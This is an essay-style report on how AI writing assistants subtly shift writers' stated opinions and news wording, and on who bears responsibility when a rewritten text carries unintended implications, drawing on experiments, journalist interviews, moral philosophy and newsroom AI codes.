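Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. Counting only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. The suggestions may not have caused all of this difference, because the model continued whatever the person had written, and someone already writing about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is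 stronger evidence that suggestions influenced what people wrote about. People with the critical model wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about connections around the world.

People took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, apparently because they spent much of the time reading suggestions.

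Three of the 19 people interviewed found the suggestions mainly intrusive. One of them, a trained writer, typed quickly to stop them from appearing. Another disliked how favourable the suggestions were to social media and wrote rebuttals, but these still took up the subjects the suggestions had raised. Professional writers may resist suggestions more than other people do, but one writer's experience is too little evidence to show this.

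### When the model writes the whole paragraph

Autocomplete affects a text while someone is composing it. A reporter who asks a model to improve a finished draft instead chooses between two complete versions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of choice in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with each of three political proposals from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then received the rating, the list or the paragraph and wrote its own version. The researchers asked writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose which paragraph they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

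Writers edited the generated paragraph in only 23 percent of cases, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of these they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they were not simply saving effort.

The researchers then had 10,017 other people, who didn't know that a model might have been involved, rate the paragraphs and their writers. The researchers compared each writer's own paragraph with the generated one, including any edits, and left out cases where the writer had preferred their own. The generated paragraphs made writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100 and more confident by 7.8 points. They also made them seem more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer.

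Writers had separately rated how acceptable they would find various changes, with 50 as the neutral point. The table compares some of these ratings with the changes that readers perceived:

| Change caused by the model | Size of the change (points out of 100) | Acceptability to writers |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

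Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that the models made the impressions less accurate, although a generated paragraph could have given a truer picture if its writer was more certain than their own clumsy prose suggested. The models also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three.

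The results for finished paragraphs are the most relevant to rewriting, and they show that giving the model a complete draft limits the distortion but doesn't prevent it. When the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, the average change across 20 qualities was about 10 points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points with an instruction to "improve" it and 4.8 with an instruction to "rewrite" it.

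A model might well exaggerate an opinion it is given and produce noncommittal text when it is given none. This could explain why these results seem to conflict with the neutral essays that heavy users of a model produced on money and happiness. Those users could leave the choice of argument to the model, while the British writers had given it a definite position or reasons to work from.

Two later studies found that readers responded to the changes. In one, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to the writer of a paragraph, and gave on average 1.56 pence more when a model had helped. In the other, with 7,996 people, generated paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human ones on a 100-point scale. Both advantages were largest where the model had changed readers' impressions most. This doesn't prove that the distortion caused the advantages, because the models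 made larger changes to weak paragraphs, which are easy to improve on.

### What warnings do

If writers accept slanted text because they don't know it is slanted, telling them should make them less likely to accept it. Röttger and colleagues tested this with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the generated paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the message said that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, that it tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

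None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. Without a message, 23.1 percent edited it and 57.8 percent preferred it. Each message went to between 154 and 185 people, so the study could have missed a small effect, but a large effect is unlikely.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Both groups' opinions shifted as much as the other participants'. Co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". One of the two teams measured whether people accepted generated text and the other measured whether their opinions changed, which makes the common result more convincing.

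Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the generated versions. Writers may knowingly accept some distortion in return for clearer prose. But a writer can also believe that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice the exaggeration in a particular paragraph, and a general warning doesn't help them find it. A more specific message might be that "may" in the draft became "will" in the new version. Neither team tested such messages, though Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions.

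### Changing the model's output instead

Röttger and colleagues also tried to reduce the exaggeration in the generated text itself, in a study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers. They first added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI makes opinions seem more extreme and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. Generated paragraphs still seemed 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own, compared with 7.4 points without the added instructions. This reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

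Their other method was more elaborate. They trained two reward models, which are programs that predict how people will judge a text, on the ratings from the main study. One predicted how readers would place a generated paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how readers would place the writer's own paragraph. For each proposal, the language model wrote several candidates, and the system calculated how much more extreme each one was than the writer's text:

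δ = |predicted position of candidate − 50| − |predicted position of writer's text − 50|

The system chose the candidate with the smallest weighted difference. It multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the writer and by 0.448 if it was not. These weights correspond to the shares of writers who objected to each kind of change. Suppose the writer's text would score 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 80 has a δ of 10 and a penalty of 6.9. A candidate at 58 has a δ of −12 but a penalty of 5.4, so the system picks the milder version even though it is further from the writer's position.

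The formula compares only distances from the middle, so a paragraph at 30, on the opposite side of the argument, would get a perfect score. A reversal is unlikely here because the language model worked from the writer's own reasons, but a newsroom using a similar method would need to check for it separately.

This selection cut the exaggeration from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the selected paragraphs to their own 48.8 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for ordinary generated paragraphs. The selected paragraphs had less of the added clarity and confidence that writers liked, probably because readers who find a text clear and confident also tend to see its opinion as stronger. A company that judges its writing tool by how often people accept the output would have little reason to use the more faithful version.

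### Designs meant to keep the choice open

A writer who receives a rewritten paragraph has to accept or reject many changes at once, or find the unwanted ones and undo them. A model can instead present each change separately, as a human editor does when marking up a draft. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) describes a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained to do this for abusive, overemotional or unclear arguments from online discussions.

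Each suggestion pairs a passage with a replacement. During training, the model received a reward when a suggestion passed three tests. The edited sentence had to stay close in meaning to the original and remain fluent if the writer accepted only that change, and the edit had to resemble those people make. The model received a further reward if the whole argument became more appropriate. Programs ran these tests and also supplied most of the scores for the finished system.

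On 225 arguments, 67 percent of the new model's suggestions passed all three tests, compared with 54 percent before the training and 62 percent for GPT-5. An earlier system rewrote whole arguments, and when the researchers split its output into separate edits, 23 percent of them passed. However, the new model's careful editing made only 42 percent of the arguments appropriate in one round, compared with 90 percent for a version trained only for appropriateness.

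Separate suggestions can also add up to a larger change. When the researchers fed the edited arguments back into the model for 11 rounds, individual edits stayed close to the sentences they changed, but the arguments as a whole drifted from the originals. The three people who compared the results ranked the final version first 82 percent of the time. They were judging overall quality and had not written the arguments, so they had no particular reason to object to the drift.

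The same thing could happen to a news report. Take the sentence "Residents complained that the plan may close some libraries". One suggestion changes "complained" to "said", another "may" to "will", and a third "some" to "several". A reporter in a hurry might find each change tolerable, but if the reporter accepts all three, the residents calmly predict something they had only feared. A tool that offers separate edits should therefore also show the original and final versions together.

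Ziegenbein and colleagues measured the quality of the suggestions but did not have writers accept or reject edits to their own arguments. This design would make changes easier to find, but it is unknown whether it would lead people to refuse more of them than the 23 percent editing rate in the British study suggests.

Another proposal, from Bhat and colleagues, is to show writers several versions, with signs of how each would change the surrounding text. They argue that a single polished suggestion feels like the default, and that this would make the choice clearer. They also suggest moving ideas that might change a writer's direction into a sidebar, and completing sentences in the text only once that direction is clear. They did not test any of this.

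Several versions from one model may share a slant. *Helping Me Versus Doing It for Me* (Nishal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an editor who picks from a set of generated headlines. If the tool consistently favours headlines that attract clicks, the editor's choices could gradually shift toward such headlines, even though the editor is always free to choose. Asking for versions that differ in a stated way, such as one that starts with the victim and one that starts with the arrest, would probably help more than just asking for five headlines.

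As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, according to Science News. This lets him form his first idea without AI's influence and gives him a draft for comparison. But the British writers had also written their own paragraphs first, and they still preferred the model's most of the time.

### What is known about journalists

Reporters may respond differently from these participants. They have training, editors and a reputation to protect, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check generated text more carefully when more is at stake. But reporters also work to deadlines and often write about subjects on which they have no firm view. Controlled experiments on how suggestions change working journalists' copy are hard to find. Most of the available studies rely on interviews, which are better for learning what journalists think of these tools than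 for measuring the tools' influence.

Nishal and colleagues showed 20 science journalists mock-ups of four tools for writing pitches, the short proposals that freelancers send to editors. Half of the journalists preferred a tool that comments on a draft and suggests changes they can accept or reject. The journalists were warier of tools that supply the main idea or the wording, because many of them work out what a story is about by writing. One compared pitching to going to the gym, which nobody else can do for you. Yet five of the 20 preferred the tool that gives the writer the least control, which drafts a pitch automatically. Freelancers don't get paid for pitching, and some said they might accept generated first drafts for quick or routine stories.

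In *On Controlled Change* (2025), a study of Dutch newsrooms, journalists described AI as a tool that doesn't replace their judgement. One had asked ChatGPT for article ideas on the anniversary of the war in Ukraine and received ten. Only some were useful, but they helped to refine the newsroom's own ideas. The journalist evidently made a selection but, as in the social media experiments, started from a list the model had produced.

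Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Most were willing to let AI change a story's form, such as its length or tone, as long as people kept control of its meaning. A producer at a German public broadcaster said this is difficult because writing that people "opened their shops again" is neutral, but writing that they "could open" them suggests that something, perhaps an attack, had prevented it.

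The researchers also had models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The adapted versions preserved the main idea but kept only about 75 percent of the points the researchers had marked as essential. Telling the models to preserve meaning raised this by about five percentage points. That is a little better than the British team's attempt to preserve people's stance by instruction, but someone would still have a lot to check.

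Some of the professionals had noticed that models steer them. One told the model to think beyond the proposed structure, because otherwise "it tends to agree with your initial approach". Another asked for research on a familiar topic and got only their own earlier articles. They generally treated these as faults that better prompts could correct. Yu and colleagues point out that a perspective missing from AI-assisted research is not visible in the finished story. A journalist can check a suggested sentence against the notes, but has no similar way to notice a question missing from the model's output.

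There is even less evidence of what journalists do with generated text. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two American television journalists used an AI tool to find an angle and write the script for all six of their short news videos over four weeks. They said they had to edit about half of the scripts for clarity, correctness and smoother language. That rate is higher than in the British study, but it comes from only two people, and the edits they described would not necessarily have changed the angle. A newsroom could learn more by giving reporters the same set of notes, offering generated drafts to a random half of the reporters, and comparing the angles, attributions and omissions in the finished stories.

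## Who should answer for the values in a rewritten text

Suppose a newspaper prints one of those generated drafts, and a man it describes complains that a sentence makes him sound guilty. The reporter may have read that sentence twice without noticing the implication. According to the ethics statement in *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News*, the reporter still bears "exclusive responsibility" for it. The statement doesn't specify the kind of responsibility, and the claim is much more plausible for some kinds than for others.

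### Answerability, blame and liability

A person is answerable for a text if others can reasonably ask them to explain and defend it. Saying "The model produced that sentence" explains where the sentence came from but gives no reason for publishing it. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post-responsibility era?* (2022) describes answerability as at most an obligation to explain one's conduct to certain others, with blame depending on how good the explanation is. A reporter with a good excuse escapes blame, but the person they wrote about was still entitled to ask for an explanation.

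Maximilian Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) separates answerability from fault with an example from Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if both are short. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty. Reporters have a duty to guard against making suspects sound guilty, so a reporter who accidentally makes a suspect sound guilty is answerable for it.

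David Shoemaker, whose view Kiener rejects, holds the stricter view that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which excludes the lorry driver. But Shoemaker thinks a harm reflects someone's judgement if it makes sense for them to look back at how they made the decision and change their approach. A reporter who could start comparing each rewrite with the draft would meet that condition. The two views therefore differ only on a reporter whose checks could hardly have been better.

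Kiener explains that under strict liability, a court can convict people or make them pay compensation regardless of what they intended or how careful they were. The lorry driver's explanation that he took every precaution would protect him from moral blame but not from this kind of legal liability.

Traditionally, people are to blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing, two conditions that Coeckelbergh (2019) traces to Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. A reporter who asks a model to shorten a paragraph controls the request and usually the decision to publish, but not the model's choice of words, and may not know what the new words imply. Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle's list of things people can be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. A reporter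 who does not know that models sometimes state claims more firmly than the original did is ignorant in this way, and even one who knows this can miss a particular case.

A reporter who misses an implication in a rewritten text may still be responsible for it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), note that traditional theories hold people responsible for bad outcomes they cause through negligence, even if they didn't intend them. They conclude that society may be justified in holding people accountable for careless errors in generated text when those errors harm others. Responsibility for an unnoticed implication therefore depends mainly on whether the reporter should have noticed it.

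### Who is speaking in a rewritten sentence

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divides the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. Usually one person has all three roles, but they can be split, as in Goffman's example of the simultaneous translation of a speech that someone else wrote for the speaker. The interpreter animates the words the audience hears, a speechwriter chose most of the content, and the person giving the speech is committed to it.

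A reporter who writes a story unaided is its author and normally its principal, while a website or printing press is the animator. The newspaper can be a principal too, since Goffman observed that people often speak for a "we" that includes more than themselves.

Goffman's author selects the sentiments and the words of a text, but rewriting divides that role. When a reporter asks a model to shorten a paragraph, the reporter has selected the sentiments in the draft, and the model supplies new words. If those words convey a different judgement, nobody has selected it. The model can't be the principal, the party committed to what the words say, because it has no position to commit to. Readers may then think the reporter and the newspaper are committed to a judgement that neither made.

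Reporters use attribution to avoid becoming the principal of other people's claims. *Footing* (Gill, 2023) describes the same technique in a medical consultation. A woman who had received blood transfusions told her doctor that this worried her children, who had asked whether she had ever had an AIDS test. This let her raise the subject without presenting the worry as her own. In "Police believe he started the fire", the reporter attributes the belief to the police. If a model rewrites this as "He is believed to have started the fire", the attribution is lost, and readers may assume that the newspaper shares the belief.

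### The case for the author alone

Whoever approves a report has the last chance to correct it. A reporter also has the notes, knows what the police said, and can call them again, while the company that trained the model knows nothing about the case. If the reporter is the only person responsible, a suspect described in the report knows whom to ask for a correction, and the reporter has a strong reason to check. If one reporter could blame the software, every reporter who used it could do the same.

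Academic publishing has adopted similar rules. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, does not allow AI tools to be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They are also not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright (COPE, 2023). COPE holds human authors "fully responsible" for their manuscripts, including any parts an AI tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has much the same policy. Its *Use of AI by Authors* makes humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI, and tells them to review it carefully because it may be incorrect, incomplete or biased.

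These rules support full responsibility, but "exclusive" responsibility is a stronger claim. In a passage that Kiener quotes, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman writes that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie" among everyone who joins in a wrong. If two editors knowingly approve a false story, each can be fully responsible, because the other's involvement is no excuse. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* addresses its principles to reviewers, editors and publishers as well as authors, so it doesn't treat authors as the only people with duties.

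Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper but observes that many human co-authors can't either. Someone who analysed the data for a large medical study may barely understand its hypothesis, and sometimes nobody can vouch for the whole study. Levy suggests that journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, reserve authorship for the few people who can answer for everything, or make each author accountable only for their own contribution. The last option would change current practice least, and AI systems would still not qualify as authors under it.

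This last option suits a news story in which one person reported the facts and another wrote the headline. It works less well for a sentence that a model has reworded, because the new implication may not be part of anyone's contribution. A newsroom could solve this by having one person check the rewrite and answer for what it implies.

### Publishers, developers and many hands

A publisher chooses the software, sets the deadlines and decides whether anyone compares the rewritten text with the original. It also puts its name on the report and earns money from it. These are good reasons to hold the publisher responsible along with the reporter. If only the publisher were responsible, a reporter who noticed a slant and left it in would not have to answer for it.

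Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that institutions train people to use language models responsibly. They also want authors to disclose substantial use, partly because the people who vet a text can only give generated passages extra attention if they know about them. But they exempt rephrasing a small amount of text to make it more succinct. That may be reasonable for an academic article, but in a crime report, even a small rephrasing can change who seems guilty. An editor who doesn't know that a model shortened a paragraph has no particular reason to compare it with the draft.

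The developer sets the model's default behaviour. If a model tends to drop phrases such as "police believe", it may do so in thousands of newsrooms, and the developer is best placed to correct it. Coeckelbergh argues that since AI systems can't be responsible, responsibility stays with the people who develop and use them. But the developer doesn't have the reporter's notes. It can explain why its model tends to drop attributions and what it has done about this, but it can't confirm whether a particular man is the main suspect.

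The researchers behind the ethics statement built the rewriting systems and released the code, but assigned responsibility for the resulting texts to the authors who might use the systems. They also urged "extreme care" in applying the models, so this assignment is not a sign of bad faith. But Coeckelbergh warns that people involved in a technological failure may have an interest in misrepresenting their part in it, and a company selling a writing tool would benefit from assigning "exclusive" responsibility to its users.

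In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The others are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. All four could arise over one misleading paragraph. The reporter could say that the software changed it, the publisher could call the change an unavoidable bug, and the developer could point to terms of use that disclaim responsibility for errors.

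Good records would help with part of this problem. Coeckelbergh emphasises that investigators need to know who did what and when. If a newsroom keeps the draft, the instruction, the model's version and any later edits, it can trace where an implication came from. If it keeps only the published text, a reporter might take the blame for the model's wording, or might blame the model for wording they wrote themselves.

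Kiener thinks that many contributors create an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, a self-driving car crashes because its software mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds up, and because its owner has fitted tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone, but both the software's designer and the owner have to answer for it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer, or make it sensible to ask somebody else first, but it doesn't remove the duty. A misleading rewrite also usually has at least two necessary causes, the model's output and somebody's decision to publish it. Kiener acknowledges that this abundance is hard to deal with in practice. Someone with a complaint could have five people to ask, and each could refer them to the next.

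### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Some philosophers worry that nobody may be responsible. Coeckelbergh attributes the term "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn and act autonomously. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for what such a machine does if they lack sufficient control over it. The developer of a language model can't foresee every sentence it produces, and the reporter who uses it doesn't choose the words. Others deny that there is a gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), for example, argues that the use of autonomous AI does not cause one.

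The argument for a responsibility gap best fits systems that act before anyone can intervene. Coeckelbergh's examples include automated missile defences, which may have to respond faster than a person can decide. With a newspaper paragraph, somebody almost always has time to read it before publication. A publisher that puts generated summaries online unread has chosen not to check them, so it can be blamed if a summary wrongs someone.

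If responsibility means answerability, there would be a responsibility gap when a person described in the text asks why it was written that way and nobody is able or willing to reply. A publisher could cause such a gap just by giving readers no way to reach a person.

The opposite danger is that all the blame falls on the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone forms when an automated system fails and a human operator with limited control takes the blame, protecting the system's reputation.

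One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made serious mistakes, such as shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored long-standing problems with the filters. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

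A reporter shortening one paragraph has far more control than those operators had, because the reporter can easily read three sentences and compare them with the draft. The analogy is stronger if the newsroom expects 40 rewritten stories per shift and the software displays only the new versions. Writers seldom edit generated text much even without such pressure. A publisher that imposed these conditions and also held its reporters solely responsible would be creating a moral crumple zone by policy.

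### Blame for errors, but little credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that blame and credit have different conditions. People can deserve blame for a harmful text they put almost no effort into, because carelessness is enough, but to deserve credit for a good text they have to show some effort or talent, or make a sacrifice. A reporter who publishes a generated paragraph without much thought can therefore deserve blame if it is misleading but hardly any credit if it is excellent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that working with language models could lead to "achievement gaps", in which people produce useful results that they can't claim as achievements.

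In a survey study published in 2024, people in Britain, China, Singapore and the United States assigned credit and blame for texts written with language models. Participants generally gave users more credit for a beneficial text if the model was personalised than if it was standard. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame for harmful texts, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people who had used any kind of model more than people who had used none.

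The British result suggests that blaming the software would be a bad defence with the public there and might make matters worse. But the survey measured opinions about blame, and those opinions can be unfair. Elish argues that many people blamed the operators at Three Mile Island too much.

The asymmetry also depends on what the reporter did. Suppose a model offers five headlines about a femicide, and the reporter picks the only one that neither blames the victim nor declares the suspect guilty. The reporter deserves little credit for the phrasing but some for recognising why that headline was better. A reporter who just took the first headline on the list would deserve no credit, even if it happened to be the same one.

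### Four versions of one mistake

An invented case makes it easier to compare these positions. A reporter has written the following paragraph:

"Police are questioning a 41-year-old former employee about Tuesday's fire at the Harlow Street warehouse. The company dismissed him in March. A police spokeswoman said officers were speaking to several people and did not yet know whether the fire was deliberate."

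The reporter asks a model to shorten it and gets this:

"Police are questioning a former employee, dismissed in March, over Tuesday's fire at the Harlow Street warehouse."

Every fact in the new version comes from the draft. But the other people and the possibility of an accident have gone, so his dismissal now looks like a motive for arson. His former colleagues recognise him when the paper publishes the story. How the reporter came to miss or accept the implication could vary:

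1. The reporter notices it and publishes the paragraph anyway.
2. The reporter doesn't notice it, but would have done so by comparing the paragraph with the draft.
3. The reporter could not reasonably have noticed. In this variant, the model keeps all the qualifications but shortens "a man who lives on Harlow Street" to "the Harlow Street man". Older residents used that name for a notorious arsonist in the 1980s, but the reporter moved to the town last year and has never heard it.
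4. The reporter never sees the change. The model first returns a faithful version, which the reporter approves. The publisher's system then shortens it again for a phone app and publishes the result under the reporter's name.

The table shows what each position implies about the four variants:

| Position | 1. Noticed | 2. Could have noticed | 3. Could not reasonably have noticed | 4. Never saw it |
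|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author alone | Reporter is to blame | Reporter is to blame for carelessness | Reporter must answer but is not to blame | Reporter must answer, unless "author" means whoever approved the final wording |
| Publisher | Publisher must answer, and may discipline the reporter | Publisher must answer, and is to blame if it left no time for checks | Publisher must answer but is not to blame | Publisher is to blame |
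| Developer | Developer must answer for the model's tendency to drop qualifications | Same as variant 1 | Developer has little to explain | Same as variant 1 |
| Many hands | All three must answer, the reporter first | All three must answer, and blame depends on working conditions | All three may have to answer, but nobody is to blame | Publisher must answer first |
| Responsibility gap | No gap | No gap | Nobody is to blame | A gap only if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the change |

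The first variant is the easiest to judge. The reporter knew what the paragraph implied and could have changed it, and so meets both conditions for blame. The model's role excuses the reporter no more than a colleague's bad suggestion would.

In the second variant, blame depends largely on the newsroom. A reporter who has half an hour to spare but doesn't compare three sentences with the draft has been careless. If the publisher allows three minutes per story and its software hides the draft, most of the blame belongs to the publisher. Under the claim of exclusive responsibility, the second reporter can be less to blame than the first, but nobody else can be more to blame.

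The third variant resembles the lorry driver's accident because the reporter took care and still caused harm. The reporter can explain what happened, apologise and correct the article. The case looks like a responsibility gap only if responsibility means blame. Shoemaker's supporters would say the reporter isn't answerable, but even they could agree that a decent person would reply to the man's complaint.

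The fourth variant is the strongest case against the word "exclusive". The reporter had no control over the published wording and didn't know about it. On Kiener's view, the reporter might still have to answer as a minor contributor, because the system worked from their text, but they could do so mainly by showing the version they approved. The publisher has much more to explain, because it decided to shorten articles automatically after approval. This variant is plausible, since publishers and platforms have already changed people's words without their consent.

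### Answering fully, but not alone

These conclusions suggest a compromise in which the author answers fully to readers and to anyone the text describes, but others share the blame for the faults that produced the text. In the second variant, the reporter would have to explain the paragraph to the man and could not send him to the developer. The publisher could still be to blame for the deadline, and the developer for a model that tends to drop qualifications. This compromise fits both COPE's phrase "fully responsible" and Zimmerman's point that someone can be fully responsible without being solely responsible.

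A defender of the ethics statement could reply that it is consistent with all of this, because it is about responsibility for the "views, perspectives and (implicit) values" in a text, not for every cause of its wording. A speechwriter may be to blame for a foolish line and be fired for it, but voters are right to ask the politician what the line meant. In Goffman's terms, the principal answers for the position a text expresses. A developer supplies words but takes no position on the warehouse fire, so it cannot share responsibility for that position.

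This reply is good at explaining why a reporter in the first two variants can't pass the man's questions on to a software company, but it doesn't show that the reporter is the only principal. The newspaper also presents the report as its own, so it too may have to defend what the paragraph implies. In the fourth variant, the reporter never adopted the wording. The defender could say that the publisher is the real author there, since the statement covers "journalists or others". That keeps the word "exclusive" by giving authorship to whoever approved the final text, but the claim then no longer implies that the journalist is responsible, and it becomes close to true by definition.

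The defender's other reply is that, in practice, if three parties have to answer, each may wait for the others and the man may hear from none of them. A single responsible author prevents this. But a newsroom can get the same benefit by naming the person who must reply first, while accepting that the others may also have something to explain. Coeckelbergh argues that the humans who develop and use an AI system owe reasons to the people it affects, and that they can give those reasons only if the system is transparent enough. The man in the warehouse story would probably want a correction and an assurance that it won't happen again. The reporter can write the correction, but only the publisher can promise to stop shortening articles after their authors have approved them.

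## What press codes and the law say about responsibility

The man in the warehouse story could complain to the newspaper or a press regulator, or go to court. Press codes and laws already assign responsibility for published text, seldom to the author alone, so none of the three would have to settle the philosophical argument first.

### What the codes require

Reporters Without Borders and its partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism in November 2023. Its accountability principle, reproduced in BAJ's *A charter on the use of artificial intelligence was created in Paris*, makes media outlets editorially responsible for using AI to gather, process or disseminate information, and "liable and accountable for every piece of content they publish". Rewriting is a way of processing information, so under the charter the outlet is responsible for a reworded crime report whatever its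 reporter did. The charter also keeps editorial decisions with people, and lists fairness, impartiality and accuracy among the values that AI must uphold. It is voluntary, and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2023) took part in the discussions but declined to endorse it because of "specific concerns from publishers".

The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the responsible implementation of artificial intelligence systems in journalism* (2024) go into more detail. A committee of this human rights organisation adopted them in November 2023. They recommend that someone in each news organisation, typically the editor-in-chief, be clearly accountable for the outcomes of using AI. Under the guidelines, editors should also look for biased as well as incorrect output, and take particular care with texts that have concrete consequences for individuals, which would include a report that identifies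 a suspect.

The Council of Europe's guidelines come closest to treating a model's wording as a question of values. Before buying a system, a newsroom should consider which values the developer optimised it for, and a checklist includes asking the developer directly. Developers should also warn newsrooms about changes to their products, since even small ones can affect editorial autonomy. Such warnings would help when a model's usual wording changes between versions, though the developer may not have noticed the change either. The guidelines also rule out replacing editorial oversight with software that encodes professional values. A checker that underlines the words on the Venice Manifesto's list would be acceptable only as an aid to an editor.

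News organisations have their own rules. In August 2023, the Associated Press told its journalists to treat anything a generative tool produces as unvetted source material, and made them accountable for the accuracy and fairness of what they publish. Reuters' principles from the same year make journalists responsible for any story that carries their name. When Reuters publishes a story automatically, its journalists must make sure that the technology meets the agency's standards. The BBC requires active human oversight of AI in its content and makes a senior editorial figure responsible for each use. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) links differences in how Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian use AI to their funding and editorial values.

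| Code | Who answers for the text | Human review | Values mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Charter | The media outlet | People make the editorial decisions | Accuracy, fairness, impartiality |
| Council of Europe | An accountable person, typically the editor-in-chief | Oversight of the output and of how the system produced it | Bias, and the values built into a system |
| Associated Press | The journalist | Required, as for any unvetted source | Accuracy, fairness |
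| Reuters | The journalist named on the story | Required, or checks on the system if publication is automatic | Accuracy, freedom from bias |
| BBC | A senior editorial figure | Active oversight and approval | Accuracy, impartiality |

All five cover more than accuracy, but they give editors little help in finding an unrequested shift. A reporter can read a shortened paragraph carefully, judge it fair, and still miss that the original draft mentioned several suspects. According to *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, research has found newsroom policies poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in tools from outside suppliers. Policies also rarely cover how to buy such tools, even though the tools' algorithms may influence editorial decisions (CNTI, 2026).

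### A "genuine opinion" written with AI

Opinion articles differ because readers expect them to take a side. On 24 August 2026, The Wall Street Journal published an article by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that many readers suspected AI had generated it, partly because of its phrasing. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI but didn't see why it was relevant. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." Paul Gigot, the newspaper's opinion editor, defended publishing the article without disclosing the use of AI, saying it reflected Druckenmiller's "genuine opinion". Other opinion contributors may also use AI without telling readers.

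Druckenmiller was in effect making the responsibility claim about himself, and few people would dispute that he should answer for the article. His argument is weaker as a reason for not disclosing how he wrote it. Röttger and colleagues found that writers often prefer generated paragraphs that make their opinions seem more extreme. A contributor can sincerely endorse a sentence that is stronger than anything they would have written, even if they never asked the model to strengthen it. Gigot's test would also be little use for a news report, which isn't supposed to express the reporter's opinion.

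### Human review under pressure

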